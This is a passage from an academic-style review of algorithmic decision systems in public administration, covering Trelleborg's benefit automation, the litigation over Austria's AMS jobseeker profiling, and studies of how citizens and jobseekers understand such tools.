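| Municipality | Decision support, or "automated handling" | The assigned civil servant is accountable | A general explanation |
| Journalist | Source code that the municipality owns | The municipality must manage it like any other record | The code |
| Union | A decision process, or a robot without authority | The municipality has delegated decisions unlawfully | An explanation that lay people can follow |

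None of these definitions would have given the cleaner quite what she needed. She could not read the code, although a journalist might find an error in it for her. A diagram of the decision tree would show her the steps but not which one had stopped her payment. A single sentence stating how much her figure for September differed from her employer's would be the most useful.

### Mundanization

The Trelleborg study interprets these disputes as "mundanization", a term from the Swedish ethnologist Robert Willim. It means developing an everyday understanding of a complex technology, which requires people to ignore or forget much of how it works. For example, someone who pays by card thinks of it as handing over money and forgets the banks and networks involved. The Trelleborg staff did something similar when they drew Ernst.

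The study adds this concept because socio-technical imaginaries are mainly about desired futures and are less helpful for explaining a struggle over what a technology is and does now. Ramel and the municipality could have wanted the same future for Swedish welfare and still disagreed about whether the code was an official record. Once people stop arguing about such a question, they tend to stop noticing the technology. A lawsuit is useful to researchers because it interrupts this process while the definition is still open.

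The study's claim that competing definitions also show socio-technical imaginaries in the making is less convincing. "Source code is an official record" is a legal claim about the present and does not describe a desirable society. The municipality's promise to let robots do the processing while people care for citizens comes much closer to Jasanoff's definition. It describes a better future, the municipality repeated it in public and reorganised its staff around automation, and a programme spread the model elsewhere. The union was also an organised group acting in public, but it asked for lawful delegation and clear information, which is not yet a rival vision of the welfare office.

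The evidence also has gaps. The study relied on three interviews, with the project leader, one civil servant and Vinge, who also supplied documents from his own complaint. Ramel's position comes from the court's decision and press coverage. The interviews included no applicants and none of the staff who left the applications team as it shrank from eleven people to three, who might have described Ernst less favourably.

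The timing makes the interviews harder to interpret. Vinge had started asking questions four months before the project leader said that Trelleborg had no fully automated decisions. The project leader may have believed this all along, or she may have chosen her words with a complaint in mind. The change from "robot" to "automated handling" may mean that the staff understood the system better, or that they had become more careful in describing it.

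### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

Unlike Trelleborg's software, which checks facts about an applicant, the system that caused Austria's longest dispute over public-sector software made predictions about people. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) began developing the system in 2016 and announced in October 2018 that it would be introduced nationwide. Its official name was the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but it became known as the "AMS algorithm".

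Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe how it was supposed to divide jobseekers.

| Group | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | More than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B, medium prospects | Everyone in neither A nor C | Most |
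| C, low prospects | Less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years | Less, with an outside institution taking over supervision |

The AMS wanted to spend its limited money where it would have the most effect. It said that in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the employment chances of people in groups A and C. But the score predicted whether a person would find work, not how much a training course would improve that person's chances, which is what the AMS needed to know for this purpose. Someone with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from the right course than someone with a 50% chance. The AMS relied on its own experience for the rule that help works best for the middle group, and used the algorithm only to identify who was in that group.

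The consequences of a low score are also disputed. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, drawing on a later court ruling, reports that people with low prospects could still use 90–95% of support measures and lost access only to expensive specialised training. This is a much smaller loss than critics feared in 2018, although the excluded courses may have been the most likely to change someone's career.

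### The "harsh reality" defence

The public dispute became much more heated because of an example in the documentation that deducted 0.14 from a person's score for being female. Caring responsibilities counted against women only. The president of the AMS said that, in the data, such duties hardly affected men's job prospects, and the AMS maintained that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

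The defence has merit. If employers discriminate against mothers, a model that leaves this out will overestimate mothers' chances, and the AMS might then withhold help they need. But the defence concerns only the accuracy of the prediction. The same deduction could get one woman more help and another less, depending on where their scores fell relative to the thresholds. Suppose that being female lowered a woman's short-term chance from 68% to 65%. She would move from group A to group B and get more help. If it lowered another woman's long-term chance from 27% to 24%, she would move from B to C and get less.

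Allhutter and colleagues argue that the model approximated the labour market through choices about which data and characteristics to include, rather than simply reflecting reality. They analysed eight key documents from December 2017 to August 2019, including papers by Synthesis, the company that developed the model, and the agency's answers to parliament and to equality and digital-rights bodies. They describe knowledge about jobseekers and the policy of treating them differently as co-produced, meaning that the two took shape together. In their view, the classification also presented unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics and left out its wider causes, which suited a government trying to save money.

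The last point needs some qualification because the model did include the regional labour market. But a shortage of local jobs lowered a person's score, and the model did not address why the region had so few. The documents also cannot show how advisers would have used the scores, which became the central issue in court.

### Five years of arguing about whether a score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where national law permits such decisions and protects the people concerned. Whether the AMS had violated this rule depended on whether its score counted as such a decision.

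| Date | Who ruled | What they said about the score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | It amounts to an automated decision, and the AMS has no adequate legal basis for the profiling |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | It is a source of information for advisers, who decide |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | It can itself be a decision, even if advisers have the final say |
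| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | It is not a prohibited decision, because advisers have a real part in the assessment |

The authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory for advisers. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but said that they did not bind the agency and that nobody outside could check compliance. It also argued that advisers with little time for each client might routinely adopt the score.

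In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. Advisers had to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves. The court said that whether hurried advisers would do so was a separate question from whether the system was lawful. In effect, the judges relied on the agency's description of how advisers should use the tool, without taking into account how they probably would.

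On 7 December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that provides credit scores to banks. The banks formally decide who gets a loan, but they refused almost every applicant with a poor score. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if another party's action depends heavily on it. Otherwise, the company could say that it only prepared the decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the score was produced.

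Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied this reasoning to the AMS in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that an adviser's final say does not settle the matter, because the division between score and decision may be purely formal. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back.

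Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) say in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the judgment classified the score as an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof said only that the score would be an automated decision if it largely determined the jobseeker's group, and that the court could not yet tell whether it did.

The agency won another part of the case. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the court classed advising jobseekers as private-sector activity by the agency because the AMS has no coercive powers in that field, so a stricter Austrian data protection rule for public authorities did not apply. Jobseekers may find this description surprising, since Allhutter and colleagues describe agreements in which they must accept obligations, including taking part in programmes, to receive benefits.

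On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining the adviser's role in detail. PPC Land reports that advisers always spoke to the jobseeker before completing an assessment, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They had training in factors the system ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing. Someone in each regional office could check implausible scores, and the agency monitored corrections so it could intervene if advisers routinely accepted the result. The court called the advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

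In Poland, staff had to explain a profile only if they changed it, whereas in Austria managers were supposed to notice advisers who always accepted the system's profiles. But rules and training show only what advisers were meant to do. The compulsory system never started in Austria, so the court had to rely on its design and a voluntary pilot to judge how advisers would have used it.

Better evidence may no longer exist. *VOL.AT's Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban also covered storing the data, and that the AMS deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020. The deleted data presumably included any pilot records of how often advisers had corrected a score. The agency lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested, only months before it first won in court.

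Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database, notes that the authority could not bring an ordinary appeal but could still try an extraordinary one. It also says the ruling supports continued use of the tool, although the tool no longer existed. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the agency would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. The hope that better predictions would place people in jobs faster had outlasted the project.

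### Profiling without a public fight in France

An employment service can also introduce profiling without a dispute like Austria's. *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024) uses interviews and written sources to examine how statistical profiling became acceptable inside the French public employment service before the tool reached front-line advisers. It links this acceptance to broader changes in how the service was organised and managed.

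Delpierre and colleagues call this "professional rationalization". Management changes the advisers' work before introducing the tool, rather than presenting them with an unfamiliar tool and then trying to overcome their resistance. By the time the tool arrives, the advisers have already changed. The researchers consider this slow process powerful and perhaps irreversible.

Something similar could happen in the invented benefit office. If the manager spent three years training caseworkers to sort files into "simple" and "complex", the renewal tool would seem to do only what they already did by hand, leaving little to complain about. A caseworker who disliked the sorting would have needed to object when the training began, before anyone had mentioned an algorithm.

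"Perhaps irreversible" is a strong claim to draw from one country. Austria abandoned its system and Poland withdrew its own after a constitutional challenge, but in both cases outside bodies intervened and staff did not reject the tool. To test the French claim, a researcher would need a service that had changed its advisers' work and then stopped profiling. If the advisers kept sorting people into the same groups without software, Delpierre and colleagues would have a good case.

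The French study also shows the limits of lawsuits as evidence, since a researcher who learned about European profiling only from court files would know a great deal about Austria and nothing about this kind of quiet acceptance. Disputes also need people who are able to start them. In August 2020, British students protested outside the education department against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, partly from their schools' past results. The algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers expected, and the government withdrew it. The students had all received their grades at about the same time and knew what had lowered them. People who apply for social assistance seldom have either advantage, and in Trelleborg a journalist and a union brought the challenges.

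### Five standards for judging the same tool

Even people who take part in a dispute may not address one another's arguments. Researchers at Roskilde University in Denmark studied documents from a controversy between 2014 and 2022 over a profiling tool for unemployed people. They found that people defended or criticised the tool using five moral standards, which the researchers call "worlds of profiling": accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy and discretion.

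The arguments in the Austrian dispute fall into the same categories. The AMS defended its system mainly as efficient, because it would direct money to people who could benefit, and as accurate, because it captured the harsh reality. Critics of the deduction for women were concerned with equity. The data protection authority's demand for a clear legal basis concerned privacy, and the courts focused mainly on discretion, meaning the adviser's freedom to depart from the score.

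When the AMS was accused of discrimination, it replied that women really did have poorer chances. This defended the system's accuracy, but the charge was about equity. Better data could not have settled the dispute, because the critics could accept every number and still think it wrong to give a woman less help on the basis of how employers had treated other women.

The final ruling was limited in the same way. Kopf said it certified that the agency had acted correctly under the law, and he criticised the earlier public "prejudgments" as hostile to technology. He had a point about data protection, since the ban had ended a project that a court later found lawful. But the judges decided only whether advisers kept enough discretion. The ruling did not refute the critics, because it left open whether being female should lower a score and whether people with poor prospects should lose access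 to expensive training.

The Trelleborg case fits the five standards less well. The municipality's promise of faster decisions belongs under efficiency, and the release of names and care records with the code was a failure of privacy. But Ramel wanted the public to be able to inspect how the municipality exercised power, and Vinge wanted ordinary people to be able to understand it. Neither demand fits easily under any of the five standards. The framework was based on one Danish profiling tool, and people in Sweden, where the right to read official records is 250 years old, may well judge software by other standards.

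## Studies with citizens: how people subject to the systems imagine them

The Trelleborg study included no interviews with applicants, so it cannot show whether they noticed any difference between the robot and a caseworker. It is hard to ask citizens about public-sector algorithms because most have never seen the software and many do not know it exists.

To study how people imagine these systems, researchers ask them to draw one, give them an example to discuss in a workshop, or read what they write to each other online. Drawing gives people time to think, but being asked to draw may lead them to form a picture they did not have before. Workshop participants can react to something concrete, though it may be a tool that the agency they deal with does not use. Online, people write unprompted, but researchers cannot ask them what they meant.

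### Drawing the AMS algorithm

In *Do Algorithms dream of fair decisions?*, Saxinger (2024) used drawings to study the Austrian system for scoring jobseekers. Saxinger interviewed seven people between April and November 2022, most of them in Vienna. Two worked for data-rights organisations, three worked for labour-policy organisations, and only two were jobseekers or people close to them. Those two discouraged Saxinger from looking for more jobseekers, because few people in their community knew about the system and some would find the subject a strain. Many of the people the algorithm would have sorted may therefore have had no idea of it.

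Saxinger gave each person a blank sheet of paper and asked what they thought the algorithm looked like. Participants explained their drawings as they worked. Some drew a technical process, such as a funnel that took in personal details. One drew the result as a gift-wrapped parcel of information. Another drew the employment service as a mountain, with a caseworker on a high balcony and the people who depended on him lying on the ground below. One jobseeker drew a loop in which the service places people in short-lived jobs and they soon return to the service.

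The mountain and the loop contain hardly any technology. A more accurate score would not bring the caseworker down from the balcony or make the jobs last longer. Saxinger concludes that the interviewees used the algorithm to talk about other problems, including data privacy, labour-market policy and the automation of work. They were more interested in who would use the algorithm and for what than in whether its decisions were fair, which Saxinger had expected to be their main topic. One interviewee said that their side would have resisted less if a Social Democratic minister had commissioned the system.

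Saxinger uses "imaginary" in Bucher's sense for each person's account of the algorithm and in Jasanoff and Kim's sense for what the accounts had in common. The interviewees had no shared vision of a better employment service and agreed mostly on what they did not want. Because several had campaigned publicly, they were closer to an organised group with an imaginary of resistance than the caseworkers in most interview studies are.

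Some interviewees had at first understood the system to be a form of artificial intelligence, and they were disappointed to find a simple sorting tool, which one called "technological frippery". They criticised it for using data from before the pandemic and for repeating the prejudices of its programmers. In every interview, someone suggested that real AI would do better. Kopf's later remark about AI suggests that the agency also thought a more advanced algorithm might be an improvement, although it disagreed with its critics about this one.

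All seven also expected the system to come back, but it did not. Saxinger suggests this expectation affected what they asked for, because people who believe a system is inevitable tend to propose improvements to it.

### Thirteen jobseekers redesign the job centre

For *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, Scott, Wang and colleagues first discussed existing systems with academics, developers, officials and civil-society groups. They realised that they had left out jobseekers, so in October 2021 they held a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants. The participants were aged 27 to 57 and came from ten countries, including Syria, Somalia and Belarus. Most had refugee status.

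The participants began by discussing their experiences with the German employment service in three groups. Each group drew anything they thought was missing from the service's website onto poster-sized screenshots of it. They then reviewed a translation of the questionnaire behind the Dutch employment service's Work Profiler. Finally, they played consultants who had to persuade the German service to introduce new services and ways of getting in touch.

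The jobseekers' additions to the website included a choice of languages, a faster job search, a chatbot and a way to message counsellors. Like the Austrian counsellors who wanted AI to do their paperwork, they were happy to have more software. But they also wanted to meet someone who had time to get to know them. One had a university degree but had been offered supermarket jobs, and another had been made to stand outside the door during an appointment.

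Most did not object to profiling. They assumed that it would resemble the psychological and skills assessments they had already taken and would tell them where they stood in an unfamiliar job market. One said that a good result would give her energy and that she could learn from the mistakes behind a bad one. Another feared that a low score would make her give up. A third said that jobseekers were already under enough pressure and that a tool that added to it would not work.

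The Dutch and Austrian services wanted profiles to help them allocate appointments and money, whereas the jobseekers saw a profile as advice to the person profiled. This difference matters even if the calculation is the same, because jobseekers have to be able to use advice, and someone whose score is low because of her age has no mistake to learn from.

Scott and colleagues therefore recommend using profiles to inform jobseekers, not to determine who gets support. They argue that better software alone would not achieve this and that the purpose of employment services would have to change. But if a service can pay for 100 training courses and 300 people want one, somebody still has to choose who gets a place, and the jobseekers' idea of profiling does not help with that choice.

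The participants had probably had better experiences of the employment service than many migrants. The researchers found them through an 18-month training course that the service had agreed to fund for them. They also needed fairly good German to take part, which excluded newly arrived refugees. Migrants who had been refused a course might have been less relaxed about profiling.

### Canada's visa system in two accounts

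*Is This Not Enough?* compares a government's description of an algorithm with how people work together to understand its decisions. Canada's immigration department uses the algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. It can approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one.

The government's account comes from two public documents. One is an impact assessment, a standard questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a long explanation. The other is a review in which the National Research Council, a government research body, praised the model's transparency. The reviewers suggested trying techniques more complex than the model's decision tree, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

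For the applicants' account, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by subject, then read the roughly 5% that clearly concerned temporary visas. The study's title comes from a post about a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stopover, and the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient.

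| | Government documents | Applicants on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Can people understand the system? | Yes, because the model is simple and the department documents it | They compare bank balances, property and family ties to guess what officers want |
| Does it treat everyone alike? | It applies the same procedure and sorts cases by complexity | They wonder whether nationality or an American visa makes a difference |
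| How serious are the effects? | Moderate overall, with little or no impact on rights | A delay or refusal can cost them a job or keep parents away when a grandchild is born |

*Is This Not Enough?* calls these differences asymmetries of knowledge, of jurisdiction, and of time and relationships. The asymmetry of knowledge is the best supported. An auditor can learn how a decision tree works by inspecting it, while an applicant who receives a standard refusal letter learns almost nothing. Applicants also had limited knowledge of how long they would wait. They treated the official processing time as a starting point and adjusted it using other people's dates. One applicant said the official time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

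The posts are weaker evidence about the algorithm itself. Applicants rarely mentioned it, and since it cannot refuse anyone, their confusion about refusals concerns the whole visa process. The department also uses Chinook, a separate spreadsheet-based tool that summarises files for officers, and immigration lawyers have blamed its standard templates for generic refusals. An applicant cannot tell from a letter which tool, if any, affected the result. The sorting is more directly connected to delays, because it speeds up routine cases, but the posts cannot show how much of anyone's wait it caused.

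Officers could not clear up the confusion about the sorting either, because the department does not tell them the rules the algorithm uses or show them its analysis of a case. This keeps them from deferring to the algorithm as Polish caseworkers did to their profiling tool, but it also means that the official who signs the letter cannot explain how the application was assigned to her.

### Trusting a service without understanding it

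Most people have to decide whether to trust an agency without knowing how its software works. In *Trust‐Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) studied how Finns do this with the country's Covid-19 tracing app and the services of Kela, the social insurance institution. They describe four heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that citizens use to establish trust: the agent, case, social and interaction heuristics. The cleaner in the invented benefit office might use such shortcuts if she judged the renewal tool by how her last claim had gone or by what a colleague had told her.

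Trust of this kind is weak evidence of an algorithm's quality. Rannisto and Vainionpää note that Finns trust their public institutions more than people in most wealthy countries do. A Finnish agency could therefore introduce a poor system and meet little suspicion at first, while an agency with a bad reputation might meet resistance even if its system is good. Saxinger's interviewees distrusted the Austrian system partly because they already distrusted the employment service.

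Trust also varies widely within countries, which national averages do not show. Saikkonen and Choroszewicz (2025), in *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States*, point out that trust is not always high among vulnerable people, even in the Nordic countries. They cite research on people recovering from mental illness, for whom the burdens of digital administration, especially when claiming benefits, led to distrust and a feeling of insignificance.

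### What is missing from an algorithm register

Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list the algorithms their agencies use. The Dutch national register is supposed to increase trust in government and help citizens, journalists and others keep it in check. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how well one Dutch city's register serves these purposes. They examined its entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare.

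Of the eight people who took part in the study, four worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman (who investigates citizens' complaints) and two for civil-society organisations. In the main workshops, six of them received a large map, based mostly on the register, of Avola and the bodies that oversee it. They had to add what was missing and mark what they did not understand.

The two people from civil-society organisations wanted to know what kind of algorithm Avola was and what happened after someone reported an error. According to the register, the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but the register did not include the results. The two participants could not tell who had carried out the assessments or whether they applied to the current version. One also noted that the register emphasised the caseworker's final say but did not describe the conditions in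 which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or having to justify departing from Avola's advice.

The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. They were more interested in what happened to a citizen than in how the system worked. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and the other observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

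A longer register entry would not have solved all of these problems. The city let the researchers read its assessment of fundamental rights, and they found no evidence of violations. But the answer to the question of how the city measured Avola's errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Because the assessment contained no figure, an outsider who obtained it through a freedom of information request would still not know how often Avola was wrong.

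de Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers with groups like these in mind, since most citizens have neither the time nor the expertise to use them. Trelleborg supports this idea, because a journalist and a union did the work there. However, no benefit applicants took part in the Dutch workshops. The ombudsman's staff know the citizens who complain, and the civil-society groups know the issues they campaign on. Neither would necessarily hear from someone who accepted a wrong decision.

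### When citizens' ideas change a system

Most of these studies collected citizens' ideas without changing the systems. Scott and colleagues turned the jobseekers' wishes into recommendations but do not report that any employment service adopted them. The Dutch city was willing to let outsiders examine its register, but the study ends before any revision.

Austria is the most promising case of influence. The digital-rights group epicenter.works, which led a campaign against the AMS algorithm, built a slot machine called the Algomat and placed it outside several job centres in Upper Austria. Jobseekers and caseworkers set switches for characteristics such as sex and nationality, and the machine rated the resulting job chances as good, medium or bad. When Saxinger changed only the neighbourhood from expensive to cheap, the result fell from good to bad. The campaigners had reconstructed the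 model from what they knew about it, so the real system's result might not have changed so much. Still, the machine gave people something to try out and argue about, unlike the probability on a caseworker's screen.

Scott and colleagues list the Austrian system among those suspended because researchers or community groups had raised concerns. This may give the campaign too much credit, because the data protection authority stopped the system on legal grounds. Campaigners may have made the authority more attentive, but neither study shows that they did. Their petition had about 4,000 signatures in 2022, which one of Saxinger's interviewees found astonishingly few in a country where unemployment affects about a million people a year. The British students who protested against their predicted exam grades have a stronger claim to have changed a system.

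People can also affect a system without intending to. Canadian applicants who believe officers want to see a certain bank balance may arrange their finances or paperwork to match. *Is This Not Enough?* warns that this could lead to misleading applications, more checks and longer waits for everyone. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the model every three months, so if many applicants followed the same advice from Reddit, later versions might be trained on the altered applications. The study does not show that this happens, but the department could check for it by looking for sudden changes in what applicants submit.

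All of this evidence comes from people who were willing and able to take part. Reddit users write in public, usually in English, and the researchers could not recover deleted posts, which may have described the most sensitive cases. Saikkonen and Choroszewicz mention Dutch people with low literacy who rely on relatives or neighbours to use digital services. They are unlikely to post in a forum, and a neighbour who fills in the form may be the only one who sees how the system behaves. Tampere University's *Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* analyses recent studies and finds that researchers had overlooked how automated systems affect the social and economic rights of marginalised citizens.

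Agencies could help fill this gap because they know whom their systems affect. With suitable privacy safeguards, a researcher could draw a random sample from the invented benefit office's log of held payments, including people who later stopped claiming, and visit everyone in the sample, with an interpreter if necessary. She could ask what they thought had happened to their money before mentioning the tool. Some would probably blame the caseworker or their employer, and some might not know that the office used an algorithm.
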